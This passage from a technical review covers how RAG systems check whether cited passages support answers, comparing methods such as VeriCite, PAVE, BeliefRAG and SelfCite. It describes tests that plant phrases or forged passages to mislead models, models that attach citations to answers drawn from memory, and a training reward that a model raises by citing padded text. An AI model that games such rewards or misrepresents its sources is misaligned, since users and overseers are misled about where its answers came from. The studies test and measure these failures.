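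Verma, Midigeshi and colleagues (2024), in *Plan*RAG*, describe a question on which Self-RAG's check made no difference. The question asks when Viking Press published the coming-of-age novel by the author of *Rumble Fish*. The correct answer is 1967, for *The Outsiders*, but the initial search didn't find the document about that novel. Ordinary RAG and Self-RAG both answered 1975, the year of *Rumble Fish*. One example can't establish an error rate, but it illustrates that ranking drafts can't supply a document the search missed.

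Pu's comparison includes a method called "Self-RAG*", which averaged 0.353, below the 0.407 for a model without documents. This method copies only Self-RAG's decision about whether to search again and uses none of its trained support labels, so the low score isn't evidence against the full method.

### VeriCite with and without its check

The cleanest test of a support check comes from Qian and colleagues, who ran VeriCite with Llama 3 8B on ASQA with and without the entailment checks. In the run without them, every statement passed, and the drafting, evidence selection and rewriting stages stayed in place.

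| | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checks | 41.59 | 70.99 | 66.95 | 68.91 |
| With the checks | 41.63 | 81.13 | 74.61 | 77.73 |

The share of sentences unsupported by their citations fell by roughly a third, from about 29% to 19%. Correctness barely changed, so measuring correctness alone would have missed the benefit. The checks also didn't make the answers less complete, at least as measured by the number of expected facts they contained.

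One weakness is that Qian and colleagues may have used the same model to check answers and to score them. VeriCite checks answers with an entailment model called TRUE, which is also part of the usual scoring method for these citation measures. If they kept that default, some of the gain could come from VeriCite keeping sentences that TRUE wrongly classifies as supported.

The system probably wasn't just exploiting TRUE's mistakes, since a different checker did almost as well. On 200 ASQA questions, citation recall was 84.9 with TRUE as the checker and 82.8 with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Llama 3 8B, a weak model, checked its own statements poorly, and recall was only 76.5. Qian and colleagues didn't run these 200 questions without a check, so it is unclear how much the self-check helped.

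They also compared the full system with ordinary prompting for cited answers, using five models and four sets of questions. Average citation F1 rose by 6 to 12 points, depending on the model, while average correctness changed by less than one point. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, however, citation F1 on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 74.9.

Many citations still failed on MuSiQue, where answers depend on several linked facts. VeriCite's citation F1 was higher than that of ordinary prompting with every model, but it ranged only from 21 to 39.

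### Speculative RAG and Self-MedRAG

Wang and colleagues left out citation tests because they were interested in reasoning. Their results therefore show whether scoring helped Speculative RAG pick correct drafts, but not whether the documents supported those drafts.

| Way of choosing the draft | TriviaQA | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.55% | 71.23% |
| Without the support question | 72.36% | 75.68% |
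| Without the self-consistency score | 72.04% | 75.89% |
| Without the drafting score | 74.05% | 75.48% |
| All three scores | 74.24% | 76.60% |

Choosing by score was clearly better than choosing at random. The support question, which produces the self-reflection score, added 1.88 points on TriviaQA and 0.92 on PubHealth. The TriviaQA test has 11,313 questions, so that gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The PubHealth gain is about nine claims in a thousand and could easily be due to chance.

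Adding the support question improved results less than the other two scores already had together. On TriviaQA, the self-consistency score helped about as much as the support question. That score is higher for answers familiar from the verifier's training, so some of the improvement may come from what the verifier learned in training.

Ryan and colleagues report larger gains with Self-MedRAG, which raised accuracy from 69.10% to 79.82% on PubMedQA and from 80.00% to 83.30% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They conclude that the method reduces unsupported claims, but they measured only accuracy and F1.

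The gains also can't be credited to the support score alone, because Self-MedRAG searches again after a low score. In Pu's comparison, a fixed schedule of repeated searches raised the average word-overlap score from 0.514 to 0.555 without rating whether each search was needed. A test that isolates Self-MedRAG's check would compare it with a version that gives every question a second search.

There are other reasons for caution. The three-point gain on MedQA could be due to chance. Ryan and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from the two sets combined, and even if all of them had come from MedQA, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two independent samples would be about 3.4 points. Their accuracy by round is also hard to reconcile with the overall result. On PubMedQA, it reached 83.3% in the second round and then levelled off, but the final figure was 79.82%. Before they added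 any check, merging two search rankings almost doubled MedQA accuracy, from 43.3% at best to 80.0%, which is a surprisingly large effect for a change in search alone.

### PAVE and sampling error

Huang and colleagues tested scoring alone, then combined it with extracting short facts. All versions used GPT-4o mini, the same search results, and 1,000 questions from each set.

| Version | PubMedQA | SQuAD |
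|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 71.2% | 62.4% |
| Extracted facts with importance ratings | 69.8% | 47.7% |
| Support scoring without extracted facts | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| Full PAVE | 73.3% | 95.1% |

Scoring alone gained 0.7 points on PubMedQA and 1.2 on SQuAD. For two independent samples of n questions with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

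On PubMedQA, with accuracies of 0.712 and 0.719 on 1,000 questions, the margin of error for the difference is 4.0 points. On SQuAD it is 4.2 points. The gains from scoring alone are well within these margins on both datasets, and so is full PAVE's 2.1-point gain on PubMedQA.

The formula overstates the uncertainty if both versions answer the same questions, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. The result then depends on how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. On PubMedQA, scoring alone gained a net seven correct answers, which would be hard to attribute to chance only if about a dozen answers or fewer changed in total. The limit is about 37 changes for the SQuAD gain and about 115 for full PAVE on PubMedQA. Huang and colleagues could settle the question by reporting these counts.

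Sampling error can't explain full PAVE's 32.7-point gain on SQuAD. Its accuracy was still 92.8% on 5,000 questions. In a sample of 100 questions with outputs from both versions, full PAVE corrected 23 of the 25 errors made by scoring alone and added one.

However, the median answer in that sample shrank from 71 tokens to 2. Such short answers leave little room for unsupported claims, so PAVE may well have reduced them. But a prompt asking for the shortest possible answer might have done the same without any scoring. Huang and colleagues didn't test such a prompt or count unsupported claims, so the gain is not evidence that support scoring works.

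### BeliefRAG in a shared test

Papers are hard to compare because each uses its own models, documents and prompts. Pu kept these the same for every method and changed only the rules for searching and answering. The test covered six sets of 100 questions. The score is the average word overlap with the reference answers, from 0 to 1, and the token count includes everything the model processed or wrote.

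| Method | Score, GPT-OSS 120B | Tokens per question | Score, Qwen3 32B | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 0.514 | 2,820 | 0.457 | 2,632 |
| Fixed repeated searches | 0.555 | 6,350 | 0.523 | 5,812 |
| BeliefRAG | 0.572 | 3,890 | 0.552 | 3,777 |

BeliefRAG beat fixed repeated searches by 0.017 with one model and 0.029 with the other. If scores have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is plausible when most answers are either right or wrong, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two independent samples of 600 questions is about 0.05. Using the same questions for both methods makes the margin smaller, but 0.017 is still weak evidence of better answers. The token saving of 35% to 39% is more convincing.

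Another experiment suggests that the ratings helped the system. Pu replaced its scores with scores from other, comparable points in its searches, so that they no longer matched the evidence. Accuracy on questions with linked facts fell from 68.5% to 65.0%, and the average number of searches rose from 1.48 to 1.81. However, the score estimates whether the model can answer correctly, and the prompt lets the model guess from memory, so the drop in accuracy may not mean that more answers were unsupported.

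In a test with deliberately false passages, BeliefRAG repeated the false answer on 25% of questions, compared with 35% to 41% for other methods. This improves accuracy, but it doesn't make unsupported answers rarer. When the model answers correctly from memory instead of copying a false passage, it replaces a supported answer with an unsupported one.

### Refinement and self-feedback in 2025 competitions

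Competition entries give some evidence from newer models. Li and Yu tested whether rewriting an answer improved its support at the 2025 round of TREC, the retrieval conference whose support ratings the previous section discussed. They submitted answers with and without a final rewrite by a GPT model, as described in *Submodular Evidence Selection for Grounded Answer Generation in TREC RAG 2025*. The prompt told the model to make the text clearer and shorter without changing sentence boundaries or citations, and the rewriting step didn't rate the evidence.

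The organisers scored each sentence 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The average score rose from 0.578 to 0.690 on the 14 topics they scored. Seven topics improved and the other seven did not change. If improvement and decline were equally likely, all seven changes would be improvements about once in 128 times. The average answer shrank from 264 to 213 words, and the two measures of how much relevant information the answers contained did not change.

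Shortening an answer can improve measured support without any support check, probably because a shorter sentence has fewer details that its citation might fail to support. Studies of support checks should rule out shortening as the cause of any improvement, especially when the checked answers are shorter.

The same competition shows why a support score should be paired with a measure of completeness. Li and Yu also built answers by simple rules from sentences in the source text, then had the model rewrite them, which couldn't add facts that the draft lacked. These answers had the highest support score, 0.843, although the organisers scored them on a different set of topics. But they scored only 0.17 for covering the most important facts, about half the main system's 0.35.

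Self-feedback did less well in BioASQ, a competition with questions written by biomedical experts. In *Can Language Models Critique Themselves?*, Ateia and Kruschwitz (2025) had a model draft an answer, compare it with the retrieved extracts, suggest corrections and revise the answer. They tested this with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and found no clear improvement over the same models without feedback.

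The effect of feedback varied by task. On yes/no questions where the organisers supplied relevant extracts, the OpenAI models often did better with feedback in the later rounds. When the models used feedback to rewrite search queries, the ranking of relevant documents got worse in six of eight comparisons. The most competitive entries used ten solved examples in the prompt instead of feedback.

In a trial before the competition, feedback reduced GPT-4o mini's F1 on yes/no questions from 0.911 to 0.833. Feedback from o3-mini, a reasoning model, produced the same drop. One model's reported accuracy of 96.2963% is 26 correct answers out of 27, so the drop probably reflects no more than two or three answers. The prompt may also have led the model to abandon good drafts, because it presented the model's own comments as "Expert Feedback" and told it to write an improved answer.

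The BioASQ results are preliminary automatic scores of answer and search quality, and they don't measure unsupported claims. They still count against the assumption that a model always improves an answer by reviewing it against the evidence.

### Calls, tokens and delay

Ordinary RAG needs one model call to write an answer. PAVE needs three, or four if the draft needs revising, and Ateia and Kruschwitz's feedback also takes three. With five passages, VeriCite uses up to 12 calls: one for the draft, five to decide which passages help, up to five to write answers from them, and one for the final version. It also runs an entailment model on each statement.

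The support check accounts for a small part of VeriCite's computation. Removing it would save only the runs of the entailment model, because all 12 language model calls would remain. A developer whose system already writes cited statements could add the same check with much less computation than the whole method requires.

Self-MedRAG needs more computation the more often it searches again, since each round repeats the drafting and the checking. With GPT-OSS 120B, BeliefRAG used 38% more tokens than a single search, but far fewer than fixed repeated searches.

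Unlike the other methods, Speculative RAG reduced delay. It took 1.93 seconds per question on TriviaQA and 1.17 on PubHealth, which was 12% and 51% less than ordinary RAG with Mixtral 8x7B. Wang and colleagues got these times by running five copies of the small drafting model at once, so the developer needs more hardware. They found Self-RAG slower, partly because it writes longer outputs that include the labels.

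### The results side by side

In each row, the first figure is for the comparison system and the second is for the system with the check, rewrite or feedback.

| Study | Scorer | Comparison | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asai and colleagues | The answering model | Self-RAG 7B and a model tuned without passages or labels | Citation precision, ASQA | 5.0 to 66.9 |
| Asai and colleagues | The answering model | The same two models | Correctness, ASQA | 31.0 to 30.0 |
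| Qian and colleagues | Entailment model | VeriCite without and with its checks | Citation recall, ASQA | 71.0 to 81.1 |
| Qian and colleagues | Entailment model | VeriCite without and with its checks | Correctness, ASQA | 41.59 to 41.63 |
| Wang and colleagues | A larger model | Without and with the support question | Accuracy, TriviaQA and PubHealth | 72.4% to 74.2%; 75.7% to 76.6% |
| Ryan and colleagues | Entailment model | One search and the full loop | Accuracy, PubMedQA and MedQA | 69.1% to 79.8%; 80.0% to 83.3% |
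| Huang and colleagues | The answering model | Ordinary RAG and scoring alone | Accuracy, PubMedQA and SQuAD | 71.2% to 71.9%; 62.4% to 63.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | The answering model | Ordinary RAG and full PAVE | Accuracy, PubMedQA and SQuAD | 71.2% to 73.3%; 62.4% to 95.1% |
| Pu | The answering model | Fixed repeated searches and BeliefRAG | Word overlap, six sets, GPT-OSS 120B | 0.555 to 0.572, with 39% fewer tokens |
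| Li and Yu | None | Without and with a rewrite | Support score, 14 topics | 0.578 to 0.690 |
| Ateia and Kruschwitz | The answering model, as written feedback | GPT-4o mini without and with feedback | F1, yes/no questions in a trial | 0.911 to 0.833 |
| Ateia and Kruschwitz | The answering model, as written feedback | Competition entries without and with feedback | Several answer and search measures | Mixed, no clear gain |

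## High scores for wrong or unfaithful answers

A draft can get a high support score and still be a bad answer. Some of these high scores are scoring mistakes. But even a scorer that follows its instructions perfectly will give a high score to a false claim if the passage contains the same falsehood. It will also give a high score to a true claim that the model produced from its training and only afterwards matched with a passage.

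### A passage about something else

Asai and colleagues describe a case in which someone asked Self-RAG who wrote *The Lie*. The model answered "Sam Harris" and cited a passage about *Lying*, a long essay Harris published in 2011. It labelled the passage relevant and the answer fully supported, and rated the response 5 for usefulness. These are the best possible values, so nothing in the output indicated an error. Human reviewers found the answer plausible but unsupported, and judged the relevance and support labels wrong because *Lying* is a different book.

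A warning sign is a name in the passage that nearly matches the name in the question. Before rating support, the scorer can copy out the two names it treats as the same, here "The Lie" and "Lying", so that software can compare them and send mismatches to a second check. Nicknames and translated titles will cause some false alarms. Near misses also make good examples for the prompt. Asai and colleagues included one in their relevance instruction, in which the question is about the minimum age for the US House of Representatives, the passage gives the age for the Senate, and the correct label is "irrelevant". However, Self-RAG was trained on labels collected with that instruction and still confused the two books.

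A model can take an unsupported claim from the question and still rate its answer as fully supported. Asked when Sunday became the seventh day of the week, Self-RAG answered that this happened in AD 321, when the Roman emperor Constantine adopted Sunday as a day of rest. It labelled the sentence fully supported. The cited passage mentions the adoption but doesn't give Sunday's position in the week, which the model took from the wording of the question. A system can catch this by turning the question's assumption into a separate claim, "Sunday became the seventh day in 321", and looking for a passage that establishes it.

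A high score may also cover less text than it seems to. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, Self-RAG labelled the first sentence fully supported. The next two sentences give his birthplace as Moscow and describe him as president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers. The passage contains neither fact, and the model gave neither sentence a support label because it kept using the passage it already had. The response still got a 5 for usefulness. Software should count an unrated sentence as failed until a scorer has checked it.

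### Outdated passages

Self-RAG correctly labelled one of its own outdated claims contradictory. It had generated a sentence saying that Rory Tapner "has served" as chief executive of the private bank Coutts since 2010. According to the passage, he took the job in September 2010 and left in February 2015.

The correct label depended on the second date. If the search had returned a page from 2014, or if the software had cut the passage off after its first sentence, the correct label for the same false claim would have been full support. Lexis+ AI made this kind of mistake about abortion law, as described in the first section.

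The warning sign is a claim about the present, often with a word like "current" or "since", that depends on a passage with no recent date. Developers can put each passage's publication date in the prompt and tell the scorer to accept such claims only from recent text. They can also have the model add the date to the answer, because a 2014 page does support "As of 2014, Tapner was chief executive of Coutts". Lawyers use databases called citators, which record whether later decisions have overruled a case, and a legal RAG system can check each cited case against one.

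### False and conflicting passages

A forged page can receive the highest support score because the scorer is not supposed to use outside knowledge. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues criticise methods that confuse whether an answer is true with whether it agrees with the retrieved text. False answers can come from errors in either the retrieved text or what the model learned.

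If the search returns only the false page, a check restricted to the passages has nothing to compare it with. If the search also returns a true one, the contradiction between them is a warning sign. Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, tested whether models act on that sign. The test takes 40 questions from SQuAD and gives each one four sets of passages:

- **Sufficient:** a passage that contains the answer. The model should answer and cite it.
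- **Noisy:** the same passage among unrelated ones. The model should still answer and cite it.
- **Insufficient:** only the unrelated passages. The model should decline.
- **Conflicting:** the original passage and an altered one with a different answer. The model should report the conflict.

For example, one question is about the year of the Sichuan earthquake, which is 2008 in the original passage and 2010 in the altered one. Two people reviewed all the cases without seeing the intended labels, and they agreed with those labels almost every time.

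Deswal also compared two prompts. The simple one let the model answer, decline or report a conflict. The other made the model first classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting.

| Model and prompt | Declined when the evidence was missing | Reported the conflict | Answered despite the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, simple | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, classify first | 20% | 90% | 10% |
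| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, classify first | 90% | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, either prompt | 100% | 95% | 5% |

Classifying the evidence first made both small models worse overall. Qwen labeled most cases of missing evidence as conflicts, and Llama answered most of the conflicting cases without flagging the conflict. Gemini, the strongest of the three, did well with either prompt. Its 5% rate is two cases out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

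The last column counts some correct answers as errors, so it doesn't give the rate of false answers. With the second prompt, Llama gave the right year for the earthquake, 2008, but the test marked it wrong because the model hadn't mentioned the conflict between sources. The models also kept the original answer in the other examples that Deswal prints. A correct date would satisfy some users, but not those who need to know that the sources disagree.

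*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes MADAM-RAG, a method in which several copies of a model each receive one document and debate the answer, and another model combines the results. On questions with conflicting documents and one correct answer, MADAM-RAG beat putting all the documents in a single prompt by 15.8 percentage points with Llama 3.3 70B and by 19.2 with Qwen2.5 72B. But on RAMDocs, a harder test that combines ambiguous questions, false documents and irrelevant ones, it raised the score only to 34.40 out of 100.

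Conflict scores are similarly limited in how much they help. Pu's BeliefRAG has a conflict alarm but still repeated the false answer on a quarter of the questions that came with deliberately false passages.

Even a perfect conflict score would not show which passage is wrong. Choosing the version that most passages support is unsafe, since ten sites may copy one mistake. A source check would compare who published each passage, when, and whether the sources are independent. The studies here give no figure for how much this helps, and Deswal's altered passages include no information about authority or date. Until there is better evidence, the cautious policy is to keep both passages and describe the disagreement. For medical or legal questions, the developer can also restrict the search to a vetted collection, which keeps out most forged pages but not honest errors.

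### True sentences that mislead

A support check tests whether the passage contains what the answer states, not whether the answer includes everything important in the passage. Suppose a passage reports that a drug cut heart attacks by a fifth but doubled serious bleeding. The answer "The drug cut heart attacks by a fifth" is true and deserves a full support score, but it would mislead a patient who read nothing else about the drug.

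Wording can mislead in the same way even if the answer omits no separate fact. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a model that was told that not all six sensors had passed a test and concluded that some had, although the statement is also true if none passed. People tend to draw the same conclusion. So if a report records that all six sensors failed, the answer "Not all six sensors passed" is true and supported, but most readers will wrongly think that some passed.

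Self-RAG's usefulness rating catches some incomplete answers. In one demonstration from Asai and colleagues, the response to a question about who is UK prime minister as of 2023 is that Boris Johnson held the post from 2019 to 2022. The response is true but gets only 2 out of 5 because it doesn't answer the question. However, the usefulness rating doesn't take the passage as an input, so it can't detect that the model left out a warning about bleeding.

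The remedy is a second check that runs from the passages to the answer. The scorer lists any statement in the retrieved passages that would change what a reader concludes from the answer, then checks whether the answer includes it. This has to cover all the retrieved passages, because an important qualification may be in one that the draft didn't cite. The scorer also needs a strict limit on what to list, or every answer will grow into a summary of its sources.

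### Correct citations and faithful ones

Even when an answer is true and well supported, its citation can misrepresent where the answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. They use the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model produces an answer from its training and then attaches a document that seems to fit.

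In their example, a user asks a model for the capital of Germany. One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model recalls "Berlin" from training and then cites the first document because it matches, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither correct nor faithful.

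Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere built for RAG, on questions that people had typed into Google:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. Software takes a short phrase that has a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and adds it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the doctored passage in the prompt.
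4. Software checks whether the model now cites the doctored passage.

The added phrase contains no fact, so a model that cites the passage for it is probably matching words. Among answers that repeated the original phrase, the model cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was retrieved but not cited in the first answer, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

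In Wallat and colleagues' test, 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation. Most real passages have no planted phrase, so the result doesn't support their description of up to 57% of citations as unfaithful. Cohere's procedure may also encourage the model to match passages to an answer it has already written, because it first writes the answer without citations and then a version with them.

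### Repeating the test with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control run without the planted phrase. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

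When they planted a phrase in a passage that the first answer hadn't cited, the citation moved there in these shares of cases:

| Questions | Claims tested | Citation moved |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia questions) | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 864 | 2.9% |

These rates are far below 57%. The models and prompts differ. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the original source to cite the doctored one. Command R+ could cite several documents, which makes it easier to add a doubtful document.

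The control mattered most for passages that the first answer had already cited for something else. The new answers cited those passages somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases with a planted phrase, but in 100% of cases without one, because the researchers had picked passages that the model cited. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues' 55% for this kind of passage may be too high for the same reason.

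Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. Citations did not affect the reward, so training did not favor better ones.

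The planted phrase tests only the citation. The answer about Ledger did not change, and the model may well have taken it from the right passage and then cited the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that the doctored passage does contain the claim's words, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions. That explanation is weak in the Ledger case, since "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't name a role or a film. For the same reason, a good support scorer should reject the new citation.

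### Why a later rating cannot detect reliance

A scorer can't detect the purer case, in which the passage really does support an answer that came from training. A scorer that works on the finished draft computes some function of three texts:

support score = f(question, passage, draft)

Suppose the model takes "Berlin" from the passage in one run and recalls it from training in another. Both runs end with the same question, passage and draft, so the scorer gives the same rating. A stronger scorer or a better prompt would not help, because the three texts contain no record of how the model produced the draft.

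Self-RAG generates its support label in the same run as the sentence, so its internal activations could in principle carry some trace of where the sentence came from. Its training did not encourage it to use such a trace, because the critic model that supplied the labels was given only the text. The training data also followed the order of post-rationalisation, since the answers came before the passages. In the 2023 system from Huo and colleagues, the model answered before any search took place, so its citations could be correct but never faithful.

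To find out whether a passage mattered, a developer has to change it and run the answering model again.

### A removal test worked through

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned this idea into a score for citations. If C is all the retrieved text, E the cited sentences and r the statement, they compute two differences:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C)

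The drop measures whether the citation is necessary: removing the cited sentences should make the statement less probable. It is the same kind of difference that Tan and colleagues used as a reward in CTRL-RAG. The hold measures whether the citation is sufficient: the statement should stay probable when only the cited sentences remain. In the sum of the two, log p(r | C) cancels:

reward = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E)

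This example uses two statements with invented probabilities. The first, that the Court decided *Brown* in 1954, is cited to the database record. The second, that a town council approved a bridge in 1987, is cited to the minutes of the meeting.

| | *Brown*, 1954 | Bridge, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with all passages | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability without the cited passage | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Probability with only the cited passage | 0.62 | 0.63 |
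| Drop | 0.09 | 3.40 |
| Hold | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Reward | 0.12 | 3.45 |

Both citations fully support their statements, and a support scorer should rate them equally. But only the bridge answer depends on its source.

But a small drop does not prove that the model did not use the record. It may have copied "1954" from the record and also been able to recall the year. Altering the passage can separate these cases. If the developer changes the year in the record to 1953 and the model now answers "1953", the model is using the record. If it still answers "1954", the result is ambiguous. Wallat and colleagues accept that a model may reasonably use its memory or another document once its source has changed. When Selvam and Ghosh altered facts in the passages, many answers repeated the false values, which is good evidence that the models relied on the text.

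### Choosing citations by necessity and sufficiency

Chuang and colleagues used the reward to improve citations without human labels. Their starting model, LongCite-8B, writes a statement and then lists the numbers of the sentences that support it. For each statement, they sampled ten lists and kept the one with the highest reward. On average, about five of the ten were distinct. They also trained the model to prefer these highest-reward lists, using 2,000 documents and questions.

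In one example, a statement about privacy law drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report. The model's first list, which left out 302 and wrongly included 305, had a reward of 0.547, compared with 0.578 for the correct list.

| Version | Citation F1 on long documents |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten lists | 77.5 |
| Training on the winning lists | 77.9 |
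| Both | 79.1 |

GPT-4o graded these citations by checking whether the cited text supports the statement. The gain shows that choosing citations for their influence also produces better-supported ones, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether the model relied on the cited text. SelfCite also doesn't change the answer when it picks the best list of citations, so it can't make the model use the document for a statement that came from training. At most, every list gets a low reward, which a developer could use as a warning.

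A model can raise this reward by citing more text. Doing so makes the drop larger, because less evidence remains once the cited text is removed, and usually makes the hold larger too. When Chuang and colleagues trained on the winning lists without correcting for length, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. They then added random nearby sentences to the losing lists until both lists in a pair were equally long, and F1 rose to 71.5.

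### Removing, replacing and duplicating passages

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) applied removal tests to whole passages and complete answers. They gave the model five passages for each HotpotQA question and picked one, where possible one that the model reported using and that was in the reference evidence. They then ran the question again with that passage removed, replaced by one that doesn't support the answer, or duplicated.

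| Passages in the prompt | Correct, Qwen3 8B (200 questions) | Correct, GPT-5.2 (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 58.5% | 69% |
| One removed | 28.5% | 48% |
| One replaced | 27.0% | 49% |
| One duplicated | 58.5% | 67% |

For example, Qwen3 correctly answered that the county containing Brown State Fishing Lake has 9,984 inhabitants, but it answered "Unknown" without the passage on that county. In a separate run without any passages, it got only 22% of the questions right, so losing one important passage was nearly as bad as losing all of them.

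GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by less than a third. Some of the answers it still got right may have come from its training, even though the prompt told it to use only the passages. Others may have come from the remaining four passages or from lucky guesses at yes/no questions. Jain and Vedam didn't run GPT-5.2 without any passages, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Duplicating a passage rarely changed the answer, but it could change other outputs. On one question comparing two musical acts, Qwen3 kept the right answer, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5. A system that declines to answer when stated confidence is low might then have withheld a correct answer because the same page appeared twice in the search results.

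### When two passages carry the same fact

Removing one passage at a time understates how much the model relied on it if another passage supplies the same information. Suppose a newspaper report also dates the council's approval of the bridge to 1987. Without the minutes, the probability might fall only from 0.60 to 0.58, a drop of 0.03 in natural-log probability instead of 3.40. Removing only the newspaper report would cause a similarly small drop. A developer could conclude that the model used neither document, although removing both would reduce the probability to 0.02.

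Jain and Vedam found this pattern in real answers. They took 51 questions for which the search had returned at least two supporting passages, and measured how much the word-overlap score of the answer fell:

| Removed | Average fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| First supporting passage | 0.205 |
| Second supporting passage | 0.186 |
| Both | 0.493 |

For seven questions (13.7% of the cases), removing either passage alone left the answer correct, but removing both made it wrong. In one of these, the model had to identify a book series. It named the right series when it had either the article on *Animorphs* or the one on a related book, and a different series when it had neither.

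The support scorer can rate every retrieved passage against the claim, and software can then remove every passage that contains the fact. If the model still gives the same answer, that answer probably came from training. Answers that combine facts from several passages need one such test for each fact.

### Controls and cost

Some answers change after any disturbance to the prompt. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) measured this with small models that answer questions about videos and cite regions of the picture. Blacking out the cited regions turned 9.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, but blacking out random regions of the same size did the same to 4.5%. Nearly half of the apparent effect would therefore have occurred without removing the cited evidence. The equivalent control for text is to remove an irrelevant passage of similar length. Removing a passage also shortens the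 prompt and shifts everything after the gap, so Jain and Vedam describe their results as sensitivity to the evidence and not as proof of what caused an answer.

Instructions to decline also complicate the result. In Deswal's test, all three models with the simple prompt declined every question once the evidence was removed. Whether they answered therefore depended on the passages, but the content of their earlier answers may not have come from them. A model that recalled the earthquake's year could still have obeyed the instruction to decline.

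Invented facts avoid that problem because the model has nothing to recall. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* gives an example about Mara Lin, founder of the Cedar Museum. When the researchers removed the passage with her birthplace, the model replied that the evidence identified the founder but not where she was born. Such tests measure whether a model can follow evidence, but it may behave differently with famous facts, because it could rely on memory instead of the passage.

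Testing more combinations of passages takes more runs of the answering model, which is usually the most expensive model in the system. With five passages, the original run and five single removals take six runs. Also removing every pair brings the total to 16, and testing every possible combination takes 32. ContextCite, an earlier method that removes random parts of the text and estimates the influence of each part, used 32 to 256 calls in Chuang and colleagues' comparison. SelfCite needs only two probability calculations for each candidate citation, or about ten per statement, and doesn't need to generate new text. But it requires token probabilities for text the model has already written, and many commercial providers don't offer these.

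All of this is affordable for occasional audits. Deswal estimates that all the Gemini runs in EviScope cost $0.56, and Khan and Bhuyan did their whole study on free hardware. But six runs instead of one would be hard to justify for every live question.

### Does reliance matter if the answer has support?

One view is that it doesn't matter whether the model used the retrieved passage to produce its answer, as long as the passage supports it. People often remember a fact first and look up a source afterwards, and the source still supports the fact. A reader who opens the record and finds that the Court decided *Brown* in 1954 has verified the claim, even if the model didn't use that record. On this view, a developer should spend money on a better support check instead of on finding out how the model reached its answer.

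Wallat and colleagues take the opposite view, especially for law and medicine. Documents in these fields are complex, so it's hard to judge by reading them whether they support an answer, and a citation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer can create unwarranted trust. Chuang and colleagues also argue that a citation should name the text the model used, not just any text that agrees with the answer. A model that starts with an answer may also cite the one passage that agrees and leave out two that don't, and the cited passage will still get a high support score.

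Reliance on the passages also matters when the sources change. If a court overrules a decision and the database is updated, a model that relies on the passages will change its answer, while one that answers from training may not. A support check should catch the outdated answer, but it may miss it if the scorer learned the same outdated rule in training.

More reliance on retrieved passages isn't always better. A model that always followed its passages would repeat every false claim in them. Developers who want to protect users from forged pages and developers who want every statement to come from a source need different behaviour from the same model.

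For a single fact that a reader can look up, whether the passage supports the answer matters much more than whether the model relied on it. Reliance matters more when the answer is a judgement, such as whether a government violated someone's rights, because the same text may be compatible with more than one conclusion. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests this kind of legal reasoning by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing which legal provision the model has to apply. If the verdict never changes, the model may be naming the provision without applying it. Two provisions can also lead to the same verdict for good reasons, so the test is clearest when the correct verdicts differ.

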